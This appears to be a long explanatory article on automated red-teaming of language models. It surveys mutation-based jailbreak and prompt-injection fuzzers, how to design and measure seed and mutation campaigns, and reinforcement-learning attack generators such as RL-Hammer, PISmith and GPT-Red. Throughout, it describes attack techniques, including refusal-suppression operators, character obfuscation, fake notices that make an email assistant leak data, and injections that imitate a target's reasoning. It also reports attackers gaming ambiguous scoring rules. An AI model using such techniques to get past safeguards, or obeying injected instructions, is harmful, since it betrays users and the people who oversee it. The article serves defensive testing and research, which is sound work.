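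Yu and colleagues then trained the target model on 1,940 examples to make it more resistant. After that, the best original seed worked on fewer than 5% of the defences, but a new search found attacks that worked on more than 10%. The researchers also ran the 20 best mutants for each goal through two commercial injection detectors. The detectors caught at least 95% of the mutants from the search on the original model but missed between 40% and 90% of those from the search on the retrained model. Yu and colleagues suggest that the retrained model's resistance pushed the search towards less obvious attacks.

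### TurboFuzzLLM: more mutants for the same budget

Sending 150,000 queries is affordable on a cheap model but not on every product. In *TURBOFUZZLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services gave their tool 4,000 queries for 200 HarmBench behaviours, an average of 20 each, and tested it on three models that are now old. On GPT-4o, it found a working attack for 98% of the behaviours, while GPTFuzzer, with the same query limit, judge and rewriting model, found one for 28%. On GPT-4 Turbo the two tools reached 100% and 58%, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo both reached 100%.

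The small budget accounts for a large part of the gap. GPTFuzzer tries every mutant on all the goals it hasn't yet reached, so 20 useless mutants would use up the 4,000 queries. TurboFuzzLLM tries the goals in random order and drops a mutant after it fails on a tenth of them, here 20, so a useless mutant uses 20 queries instead of 200. Without this rule, TurboFuzzLLM's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31%, the largest drop from removing any single feature. With 20,000 queries instead of 4,000, GPTFuzzer reached 69%.

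If the tool gives up on a mutant early, it can miss goals that the mutant would have reached. A mutant that would work on 10 of the 200 goals has a 34% chance of failing on all of the first 20. Goel and colleagues added an operator that changes nothing, so that the tool can try an old mutant again on the goals it skipped. But this can help only mutants that worked on at least one goal, because the tool discards the others.

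They also added five operators that do change the text. Two are fixed transforms. One adds rules against common refusal phrases, and the other supplies the opening of a compliant answer. The other three operators use a model. One adds text at the end of the template, and two show the model earlier successes. The more useful of these two shows an original template beside its successful descendant and asks the model to change a different template in the same way, which condenses a series of mutations into one step. Without the five new operators, the success rate on GPT-4o was 54%.

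TurboFuzzLLM also learns which operators work best on the descendants of each original template. Without its learned choice of operators and templates, the rate was 76%.

The templates also worked on goals that weren't used in the search. On 100 new questions, the 38 templates found for GPT-4o together succeeded on 97%, and the best single template succeeded on 69%.

### Searches that learn more from a reply

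GPTFuzzer reduces the target's reply to a single number and doesn't pass the reply to the rewriting model. If the email assistant answers that it can't write to unknown addresses, GPTFuzzer records the failure but not the reason. PAIR, another automated method, has the generator use the target's reply to refine its attack, so the next email could try to make the address look familiar.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) explores several such refinements at once. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) describes TAP as searching a tree of prompts that the generator writes and dropping the unpromising ones. TAP's tree contains attempts to improve an attack, while GPTFuzzer's tree records which reusable template each new one came from.

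Goel and colleagues report that TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 97% of the HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 42% for TAP and 39% for PAIR. The comparison is rough because they took the TAP and PAIR figures from the original HarmBench results and did not rerun those methods with a budget of 4,000 queries.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks, combines parts of the better ones, makes small changes and carries the best results into the next generation. AutoDAN does this with a genetic algorithm. In the same comparison, it succeeded on 97.5% of the behaviours on Zephyr 7B, a small open model, but on only 10.5% with R2D2, a model trained to resist a different automated attack. A high success rate on one target is therefore a poor guide to the next. (GPTFuzzer is itself close to evolutionary search, since it combines attacks and keeps the ones that work.)

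Recent methods also try to learn from failed attacks. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a flat refusal from a hesitant one. TriageFuzz, the method in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), scores how strongly the target refused and continues from the mutants that drew the weakest refusals. It also estimates which parts of a prompt contribute most to the refusal and concentrates its changes there.

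Mastermind, from *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026), mutates the strategy instead of the wording. Each member of its population is a combination of strategies, which the tool turns into a plan for a whole conversation. Crossover merges the combinations of two parents, and mutation adds or removes a strategy. This could help with the limit Yu and colleagues acknowledged, though Mastermind still draws on a stored list of strategies.

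### Changing meaning and characters together

Most of these searches produce fluent text, which *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) describes as a substantial limit on what they can find. In *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to alter an attack's meaning and characters together. Their meaning-level operators replace words with synonyms, add context or reorder parts of the prompt. Their character-level operators insert spaces or invisible characters, replace letters with digits, or encode some of the text.

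The tool PromptFuzz-SC picks a random operator 20% of the time. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest value of (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the operator's number of successes and n its number of uses. An untried operator scores 0.5, so it ranks ahead of one that has worked 3 times out of 10, which scores 0.33. After a success, the tool tries up to five more small changes to the attack that worked.

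Ren and colleagues targeted a DeepSeek model but do not name its version, so its age is unclear. Budgets ranged from 25 to 200 queries. They varied the target's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, and the maximum length of its replies. The table shows the average share of queries that succeeded.

| Target's settings | Meaning only | Characters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
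| Temperature 0.3, length 256 | 15.2% | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| Temperature 0.3, length 512 | 18.1% | 17.7% | 20.2% |
| Temperature 0.7, length 256 | 17.1% | 14.1% | 16.6% |
| Temperature 0.7, length 512 | 16.7% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Average | 16.8% | 17.9% | 18.9% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the combination performed best overall. However, its average was the highest by only 1 percentage point, and it came first in just one of the four settings. It also needed slightly more queries per success, averaging 36.5 against 34.1 for meaning alone and 34.8 for characters alone.

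They also observe that successful combined attacks used meaning-level and character-level operators in a ratio of about 3 to 2. But the tool was set to sample the operators in that ratio, so this doesn't show which mixture works best.

The judge is another weakness. It counts a reply as a success if the reply contains no sign of refusal, does more than say yes, and has at least 40 characters of relevant content. But relevance is hard to check with fixed rules, so a confused paragraph from a model that misread an encoded request could count as a success. Answers in rare languages inflated keyword-based scores in a similar way in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

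### Mutants that only seem to work

Judging errors matter more in a search than in a simple count, because the search adds each false success to its pool and generates new attacks from it. GPTFuzzer's judge was a small classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on replies they had labelled by hand. On a separate set of replies, it correctly identified 94.1% of the real successes and wrongly marked 2.7% of the failures as successes, beating GPT-4 on both measures. But if only 1 in 100 mutants really worked, 10,000 mutants would yield about 94 real successes and 267 false ones. The problem grows as targets get better at resisting attacks, since real successes become rarer while the judge's error rate may stay the same.

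Mutation can also change what an attack asks for. A rewrite of the email might ask the assistant to summarise the note that contains the marker without asking it to send anything out, in which case the assistant does nothing wrong by complying.

Moshood and colleagues measured how often such false successes occur on two much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They altered 97 harmful requests with seven operators, without using the models' replies to guide the changes, and ran the resulting 1,836 mutants on both models. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with the mutant. People then checked whether each mutant kept the original's harmful intent and whether the reply really complied. Only 19 cases, or 6.1%, passed both checks.

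Those 19 cases came from five of the seven operators, so blind mutation found real failures in models that refused more than 95% of the original requests. But the 19 cases make up only about 0.5% of the 3,672 replies. The classifiers alone would have put the figure at 8.5%. Software can seldom check whether a jailbreak worked as simply as it can check for a planted marker, so someone has to read both the mutant and the reply before counting a success.

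## How do seed campaigns and mutation campaigns differ?

A tester can devote a test run to writing new attacks or to altering old ones. These two kinds of run seem to have no established names, but most of the vocabulary comes from fuzzing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, defines a fuzz campaign as one execution of a fuzzer on a particular program with a particular security policy, the rule a bug would violate. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) adds that the testing conditions stay fixed throughout the campaign.

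Fuzzers are also classified by how they make inputs. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (2019) describes three types. A generation-based fuzzer builds inputs from a specification of the expected format, a mutation-based fuzzer blindly alters existing inputs, and an evolutionary fuzzer uses the results to choose what to alter next. *DARWIN* (2022) uses only two classes, generational and mutational, and counts guided mutation as mutational.

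By analogy, a seed campaign is a test run that creates new attacks to cover many goals, entry points and strategies. The tester's plan takes the place of the format specification. A mutation campaign alters existing attacks, usually guided by how the target responded. If the target's version or the judge changes halfway through, a new campaign begins, because the results before and after the change come from different tests.

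The meaning of "mutant" varies even within fuzzing. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) uses the word for any program a fuzzer generates, whereas in attack generation a mutant is always an altered version of a parent attack. Some tools are also hard to classify as running one kind of campaign or the other. *PAPILLON*, a mutation tool for jailbreaks, starts with an empty pool of seeds, so nobody has to supply it with attacks to alter.

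### What each campaign is for

Suppose a seed campaign on the email assistant shows that a false notice from the IT department makes the assistant send out the marker BLUE-HERON-42. The owner now knows that one cell of the grid is weak. A mutation campaign starting from that email could show whether the notice still works when it is shorter, comes from another department or makes no claim of authority. If dozens of versions work, the assistant probably obeys instructions in emails generally, and blocking the phrase "IT department" would achieve little.

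| | Seed campaign | Mutation campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which kinds of attack work? | How far does a known weakness extend? |
| Input | Application description, threat model, and lists of goals, entry points and strategies | Existing attacks and a set of mutation operators |
| Feedback | The generator can write the attacks without it | The target's replies usually decide what to alter next |
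| Stopping rule | Every possible cell has its quota of valid attacks | The search reaches its goals, stops improving or runs out of queries |
| Main cost | Writing and reviewing varied attacks | Querying the target and checking apparent successes |
| Usual success rate | Share of seeds that worked, by cell | Share of goals reached within a budget |

A seed campaign has a natural end. Three seeds for each of the 312 possible cells make 936 attacks, and sending each attack once produces 936 replies from the target. A mutation campaign can continue indefinitely, because the next mutant might always work.

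The budget for a mutation campaign can be far smaller than PromptFuzz's. *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, describes a tool that by default tries 20 attacks in each of three generations, or at most 60 requests. The tool also stops if its best score does not improve for three generations in a row. Jannawar reports that some runs stopped this way just short of the score that counts as a success, and suggests waiting four or five generations.

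Using feedback adds another source of error. If requests arrive too fast and the target drops some, Jannawar's scoring treats the error messages as weak results. The search may then discard a good attack that the target never processed.

### What the success rate counts

In a seed campaign, the tester can compare the success rates of different cells because each cell gets the same number of tries. The average over the whole grid means less, since it depends on which goals and strategies the tester chose to list.

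In a mutation campaign, the share of mutants that worked depends on the search as well as the target, because a search makes more attempts where earlier ones succeeded. Testers therefore tend to report the share of goals reached instead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published attack success rates measure the share of goals reached, although the name suggests a share of attacks. A tester can raise such a rate by allowing more tries per goal.

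One example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model. The first method succeeded on 31% of the requests and the second on 89%, but the first was judged on one answer per request and the second on the best of 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a tester who wants to know what mutation adds should resend the unaltered seeds as often as the search sends mutants.

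A failed search is also hard to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses invented figures to show why. Suppose a campaign finds a working attack on 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails on a new target, the odds that the target is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). If the campaign instead succeeded on 85% of acceptably safe targets, a failure would lower the odds by only a third (0.1/0.15 is about 0.67). The success rate on unsafe targets is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how reassuring a failure should be. To find out, a tester would have to run the same campaign on a target with a known weakness and on one already thought acceptable.

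### Why 1,000 mutants are not 1,000 trials

If a tester makes 50 mutants from each of 20 seeds, the target faces 1,000 attempts. But mutants of the same seed usually share an idea, and a target that resists one of them will often resist the others. Kaur applies a standard statistical correction for such families, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of mutants per seed, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of mutants from the same seed, which is 0 if their outcomes are independent and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number, which is roughly how many independent attempts would carry the same information. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 39 independent ones.

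The same assumption shows where extra effort pays off:

| Seeds | Mutants per seed | Attempts | Design effect | Effective attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 25.5 | 39 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 250.5 | 40 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 13 | 77 |

Using ten times as many mutants adds about one effective attempt, while using twice as many seeds nearly doubles the total without more queries. The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption, and at 0.1 the first design would give about 169 effective attempts. Testers can estimate the correlation from their own results.

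The difference is greatest when every attack fails. After 1,000 independent failures, a tester could say with 95% confidence that the success rate of such attacks is below 0.3%. After 39, the limit would be about 7%. This second figure is rough because 39 is an effective number, which Kaur cautions is not a true sample size, recommending instead a model that includes the correlation directly. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents on leading models and found that none contained the information needed for this correction.

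The correction suits mutants that a tool makes without feedback. In a guided search, each attempt also depends on the results of earlier ones, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. To get a second trial, the tester has to start over without using any results from the first.

### A fixed library against evolved attacks

Jannawar compared a fixed set of attacks with a mutation campaign on three versions of a chatbot, all built on a locally hosted model. The first had basic safety instructions. The second had extra instructions to resist injections, and the third could also retrieve documents, some of them restricted. The fixed set had 279 prompts from hacking contests, a red-teaming competition and published research, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

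The search started from the library's ten jailbreaks. In each generation it kept the highest-scoring attacks, and GPT-4o rewrote them to improve their weakest points. An attack counted as a breakthrough if it scored at least 0.85 out of 1 under fixed rules based on signs such as missing refusal phrases and leaked passwords.

| Target | Library prompts that worked at least partly | Starting jailbreaks that already worked | First breakthrough |
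|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 39.8% | 5 of 10 | Generation 3 |
| Hardened instructions | 13.6% | 2 of 10 | Generation 5 |
| Hardened, with documents | 20.1% | 2 of 10 | Generation 4 |

(The first two percentages include 82 document-retrieval prompts that did not apply to those targets. Without these prompts, they would be 56.3% and 19.3%.)

The full library had worked at least some of the time on all three chatbots in Jannawar's table of search results, and so had some of the jailbreaks from which the search began. These results therefore don't support the thesis's conclusion that evolved attacks succeeded within three to five generations against targets that had resisted the full library. The thesis also mentions targets on which no library prompt had worked, but the table doesn't include them.

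The comparison has other weaknesses. Jannawar sent each library prompt only once, whereas the search could have made up to 100 attempts by the fifth generation, and the two methods used different tests of success. Jannawar also ran the search only once per target, and so treats the results as proof that such breakthroughs can happen and does not estimate how often they do. The thesis says the runs used the default settings, but those allow only three generations, so a tester who kept to them would have missed the breakthroughs on the two hardened targets.

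Jannawar also observes that the seeds limit how original the search's attacks can be, since the successful ones were developed versions of the original jailbreaks. A larger mutation budget is therefore a poor substitute for more varied seeds.

### How random seeds change the result

The random seed that determines a program's random choices can affect a mutation campaign as much as the tester's design does. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Empirical Case Study* on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. They adapted Go-Explore, a search method that saves situations it has reached, returns to one and tries altered actions from there.

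The search needs a rule for deciding whether a situation is new. Bhatt and colleagues compared a simple rule, based only on the names of the tools the agent had used, with a detailed one that also included the user's messages. They ran the search with each rule for 90 seconds with the same five random seeds and counted the security alerts.

| Random seed | Simple rule | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
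| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The eightfold variation that Bhatt and colleagues attribute to random seeds is the gap between the two rules when both used random seed 42. A tester who tried only that seed would have concluded that the detailed rule was eight times better. Across the other four seeds combined, each rule produced seven alerts.

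Across the experiments, 70% to 90% of the alerts were false. The researchers acknowledge that the same doubt applies to most of the paper's other comparisons, which used only random seed 42. In their data, the averages stabilized after three or four random seeds, but they looked at only one ordering and don't offer this as a general rule. It is safer to conclude that a single run is weak evidence of which search method is better or whether a target has improved.

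### When a mutant leaves the approved goal

Before a campaign, someone usually decides which attack goals are acceptable. Sending a meaningless marker to an address the tester controls is a safe goal even if the attack succeeds. But the goal can change when a model rewrites the attack. A mutant with a less demanding goal than its seed usually produces a false success, while one with a more demanding goal can do real damage. For example, a mutant of the IT notice might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox, or to send the marker to a stranger's address.

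The scoring can encourage this drift. In Jannawar's tool, 25% of the score depends on signs of leaked information, such as passwords and access keys, and only 10% on patterns that the tester supplies. A reply that reveals a real password could therefore score higher than one that reveals only the marker, and the search would then develop the attack that produced it.

*NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) describes a tool that gives higher scores to more harmful replies. Once an attack scores 80 out of 100, the tool applies stronger alterations meant to make the failure more severe. This makes sense for finding the worst possible failure, but it would probably steer a campaign away from a goal that someone chose because it was harmless.

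Drift also builds up over generations. If each rewrite had a 2% chance of changing the goal, and later rewrites never changed it back, about 18% of the tenth generation would have a different goal. Jannawar used GPT-4o for the rewriting partly because mutants from the smaller local models tried had strayed from the parent attack.

Each mutant needs its own check before it is sent to the target, because reviewing 20 seeds does not cover the 1,000 mutants made from them. At this scale, software has to do the checking. Reading only the successful mutants afterwards is too late, because the target has already received the others and may have acted on them.

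### Which campaign to run, and when

For a new application, the seed campaign should come first, since a mutation campaign needs existing attacks to alter and will mostly find attacks similar to those. The same applies when an existing application gets a new tool or data source, because no earlier attack will have used that entry point.

The seed campaign's results then help the tester choose what to mutate. Successful seeds and near misses are the obvious candidates. As GPTFuzzer's results showed, some failed seeds are also worth mutating, especially in cells where a successful attack would do great damage.

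A tester can also switch back and forth. After each attack, NAAMSE chooses its next step from the score:

- Below 50, it abandons the attack and picks one from a different part of its collection.
- From 50 to just under 80, it looks for similar attacks.
- From 80 to just under 100, it mutates the attack.
- At 100, it treats that area as exhausted and moves elsewhere.

The collection holds more than 128,000 existing attacks, so picking from it only partly replaces writing new seeds. In a ten-step test against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full method averaged 79.8 points, mutation alone 54.8, and choosing from the collection without mutation 42.9. Pai and colleagues conclude that mutation alone gets stuck on weak attacks. That is plausible, but they compared only one run of each method, and the first attack scored 80 in the full run and 47 in the mutation-only run. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the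 mutated attacks and judged the replies.

It makes sense to return to writing seeds when a search keeps finding attacks of the same types. In another experiment, Bhatt and colleagues increased the number of separate search agents from 20 to 100. The number of confirmed attacks kept growing, but the number of attack types stayed at four.

After a repair, mutants help testers tell whether the developers fixed the weakness or only blocked one wording. The tester first resends the original attack and then its saved mutants. If the developers used some of those mutants to train the model or write a filter, the tester should check with mutants of different seeds, because mutants of the same seed may be so alike that the repair in effect already covers them. Kaur recommends reporting results both on variants of known attacks and on kinds of attack that the developers did not use.

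Saved mutants are fitted to the old target, so the tester should also run a new mutation campaign against the repaired target, as Yu and colleagues did after retraining PromptFuzz's target. The new campaign needs the same budget as the one before the repair and must be run with several random seeds. Otherwise, a change in the success rate may not come from the repair.

One success confirmed by a person shows that the weakness remains, while fifty failed mutants of a single seed are much weaker evidence that it is gone. Testers can use a few new seeds for neighbouring cells to check whether the same false notice now works in a calendar invitation, and some ordinary requests to check whether the assistant can still summarise an email. Jannawar recommends retesting whenever the system prompt, the documents the application retrieves or the underlying model changes.

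## What changes when the generator is trained to attack?

Most mutation tools improve a pool of attacks and leave the model that writes them unchanged. A tester can instead use the results to adjust the generator's parameters, so that what works on one goal also helps with others. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, and their generator ended up putting the word "invisible" in most of its questions. Researchers call it mode collapse when a generator settles on a few strategies and repeats them. Later methods have had to deal with both mode collapse and targets so resistant that the generator has almost no successes to learn from.

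### Turning success into a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and has its parameters adjusted so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Many recent attack generators use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For one attack goal, the generator writes a group of attacks. The tester sends each to the target, and the judge usually scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The training program then calculates an advantage for each attack:

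A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

r is the attack's score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the scores in its group. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the generator writes eight emails that try to make the email assistant send out the marker BLUE-HERON-42, and two of them work. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful email gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. After thousands of such groups with different goals, the generator will tend to write attacks that share whatever the successful ones had in common.

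If all eight emails fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. This is usually what happens with a well-defended target. If each attack has a 1% chance of working, only 7.7% of groups of eight will contain a success, and if the chance is 0.1%, only 0.8% will.

Prompt injection makes the problem worse, as Chen, Zhang and Tramer explain in *Learning to Inject* (2026). An attack succeeds only if the target calls a particular tool with the right parameters, and random attempts almost never make that happen. Chen and colleagues therefore add a reward based on comparisons between attacks, so that two failures can get different scores. They also reward attacks that leave the user's own task intact. But they train separately on each pair of attack goal and user task, so their method is closer to searching for individual attacks than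 to training a general attacker.

### Learning from rare successes

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, a method for training a model to write prompt injections. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 310 attack goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one that the attacker wants it to use.

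Ordinary GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% when the target was also Llama 3.1 8B, but stayed near zero against commercial models and models with special defences. Training on the easy target first, then switching to a harder one, didn't help because the generator had already overfitted to the easy one.

Wen and colleagues instead trained the generator against an easy target and a robust one at the same time. An attack earned partial reward for beating one target and full reward for beating both, so the generator could learn from early successes on the easy target while training still favored attacks that also beat the robust one.

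They also removed a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. They required the generator to put each attack between two markers because it sometimes wrote endless text without them. When they gave a separate reward for using the markers, the generator learned to use them and neglected the attack.

The generator succeeded on 98% of the test goals against GPT-4o when it trained on both targets, and on about 0% when it trained only on the easy target. The table shows how well such attacks carried over to other models. Each generator also trained on Llama 3.1 8B as its easy target.

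| Robust target in training | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success on Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

Each of the four generators did best on the model it had trained against, and none succeeded on more than 1% of the goals against GPT-5. A generator trained on GPT-5 and its smaller version reached 72% against GPT-5. (The paper's text gives a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its own results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are lower.) A trained generator's low success rate may therefore only mean that it trained on a different model.

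The agent's short list of tools probably also helped. In AgentDojo, where the agent has all the tools of its environment, RL-Hammer's success rate was 51% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The better of the two fixed attacks it was compared with reached 21% and 12%.

Training also takes a lot of computation. A full run makes 40 passes through the 310 goals and produces eight attacks per goal on each pass, for a total of 99,200 attacks. Sending each attack to two targets requires nearly 200,000 replies. The finished generator can write attacks for new goals without a new search, so training makes most sense for a tester who will use the generator many times.

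*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained the generator on the robust target alone and changed the learning rule instead. The main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small model that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions. With ordinary GRPO, the generator copied the details of its few lucky successes. As its attacks became more alike, it was less likely to find a new strategy, and eventually the groups of attacks that GRPO compares varied too little for it to learn from them.

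PISmith counters this with a bonus for keeping the generator's word choices varied. The bonus is larger when successes are rare, and it applies only when variety falls below a set level. Without that threshold, the bonus would dominate early training and reward incoherent text.

PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by a weight:

weight = 1 + (w − 1)(τ − s)/τ

Here s is the share of successes, τ a threshold and w the maximum weight, for example 5. The weight stays at 1 once s reaches the threshold. With w = 5, a success counts three times as much when s is half the threshold, and nearly five times as much when almost every attack fails. GRPO already favours rare successes to some extent, but Yin and colleagues found that this wasn't enough. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four successes gets 1.

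The tests of single attacks covered 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions from documents. The generator had trained on 100 examples from only one of these sets.

| Training method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% |
| With extra weight for successes only | 9% |
| With the variety bonus only | 57% |
| PISmith, with both | 87% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |

The variety bonus clearly mattered more, but the extra weight added another 30 percentage points once the generator was producing some successes.

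Agents were harder to attack. On AgentDojo, a single attack from PISmith succeeded in 24% of cases against GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. Yin and colleagues then added more open-ended tasks from another benchmark to the training, and the rate rose to 52%. The first result therefore partly reflected the generator's training tasks, and would have made the target look safer than it was.

Ma and colleagues compared RL-Hammer and PISmith with AutoDojo, which searches by rewriting attacks, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Both trained methods did better against nearly every defence when given their full published training schedules, PISmith by a large margin. AutoDojo was still the strongest method against eight defences. Ma and colleagues developed AutoDojo themselves, but their result is a reason to doubt that a trained generator always beats a good search.

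### Rewarding variety

A generator can reach a high success rate with a single idea. In one of Wen and colleagues' runs, the generator learned to put polite sentences before and after the attacker's instruction without changing the instruction. They point out that a tester could then reuse those sentences without the generator.

OpenAI had tried to avoid this kind of repetition earlier. It wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. Its method, described in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives each model-written goal its own success test. The generator is rewarded for passing that test and also for producing attacks that differ from its past attempts.

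Each goal should have its own success test, because if any forbidden reply earned the reward, the generator could elicit the same easy one every time. With separate tests, it has to elicit the particular result specified in each goal, although it could still use one strategy for all of them.

A reward for novelty should discourage the generator from repeating similar attacks, but it works only as well as its measure of difference. Wen and colleagues tried four such rewards, based on wording or meaning. The diversity scores rose, but often because the generator changed capital letters or put irrelevant text before the attack, so a tester who looked only at the scores would have overestimated how varied the attacks were.

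### Training the attacker and defender together

Another way to discourage repetition is to train the target too, using the attacks that beat it. An overused strategy then stops working, and the attacker has to find another. Researchers call this self-play, after programs that learn games by playing against themselves.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses one model as both attacker and defender. The model first rewrites a harmful request as a jailbreak, then answers the jailbreak as the defender. Another model judges the exchange, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains on harmfulness and refusals. Training also includes harmless requests that the attacker makes look suspicious, so that the defender doesn't learn to refuse everything.

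The attacker earns an extra reward if a harmful request stays harmful after rewriting and a harmless one stays harmless. This catches some of the goal drift that affects mutation campaigns. But a request about theft could turn into one about fraud and still earn the reward, since both are harmful.

Self-RedTeam's attacks were 21.8% more diverse, by an embedding-based measure, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That second attacker used similar patterns even for different requests, and its attacks grew more alike during training.

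Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender would answer every prompt safely if the game reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose a plain refusal scores 0 and an unsafe answer scores less. The defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium its score can't be below 0. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and do better, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

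In practice the guarantee is much weaker. Training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" here means safe according to the model that judges the answers. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that produce harmful answers the judge rates as safe.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in July 2026, applies self-play on a far larger scale, mainly to prompt injection. Its training started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented training run devoted to safety.

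Each round of training works as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses where GPT-Red may place its text and sets an attack goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of zero.
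5. The system inserts a valid attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward for reaching the attack goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Both models train on the results.

GPT-Red can change only one entry point per task, a single tool response or a set of files that an outsider could plausibly have altered. For the email assistant, it can write the body of one incoming email but can't change the user's request or the assistant's standing instructions. Without this limit, the easiest way to earn the reward would often be to rewrite something that no real attacker could change.

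Programs and language models check that the attack respects the limits, and may also require a certain length or the data format that the tool normally returns. For jailbreaks, further filters reject conversations that don't resemble plausible use, and attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to translate it. The translation gives the attacker little new, so rewarding such attacks would teach GPT-Red to write the harmful content itself.

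Some questionable attacks still counted as successes in OpenAI's training runs. In one example, the defender had instructions not to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities. Some of the counted successes therefore reflect flaws in the rules or the scoring rather than real weaknesses in the target.

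GPT-Red can also write programs that test many versions of an attack at once. In another example, the target had to name whichever car brand came first in a message. The message contained "Audi" and then "BMW", but a label marked the part with "Audi" as not belonging to the message. GPT-Red tried five different labels, five times each. Four made the target answer "BMW" every time, and the fifth did so only one time in five. During training, GPT-Red often also saw the target's full response and its output probabilities, which an outside attacker usually can't see.

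### Why GPT-Red trains against several defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was learning too. This was probably because the attacker needed only one working strategy at a time. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, made the attacker look for each defender's weakness.

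To show this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had fitted them to individual models. This is weaker evidence about variety within the attacks on any one defender, since the attacker could have used a single strategy against each.

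*Heads of Security* (2026) gives a small example of the same fitting. It trained RL-Hammer attackers against two differently defended models. The attacks on one model were long and kept repeating the requested action, while those on the other were short and claimed that the necessary permissions were already in place. The comparison covers only two attack goals, and the short attacks failed, so it shows that the strategies differed but not which features made an attack work.

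GPT-Red's attacks also changed as the defenders improved. Early in training, the attacker wrote simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later, it began to imitate the target's own reasoning, so that the target mistook the planted instruction for a conclusion it had already reached. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI and researchers elsewhere discovered this strategy independently at about the same time.

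### GPT-Red's results

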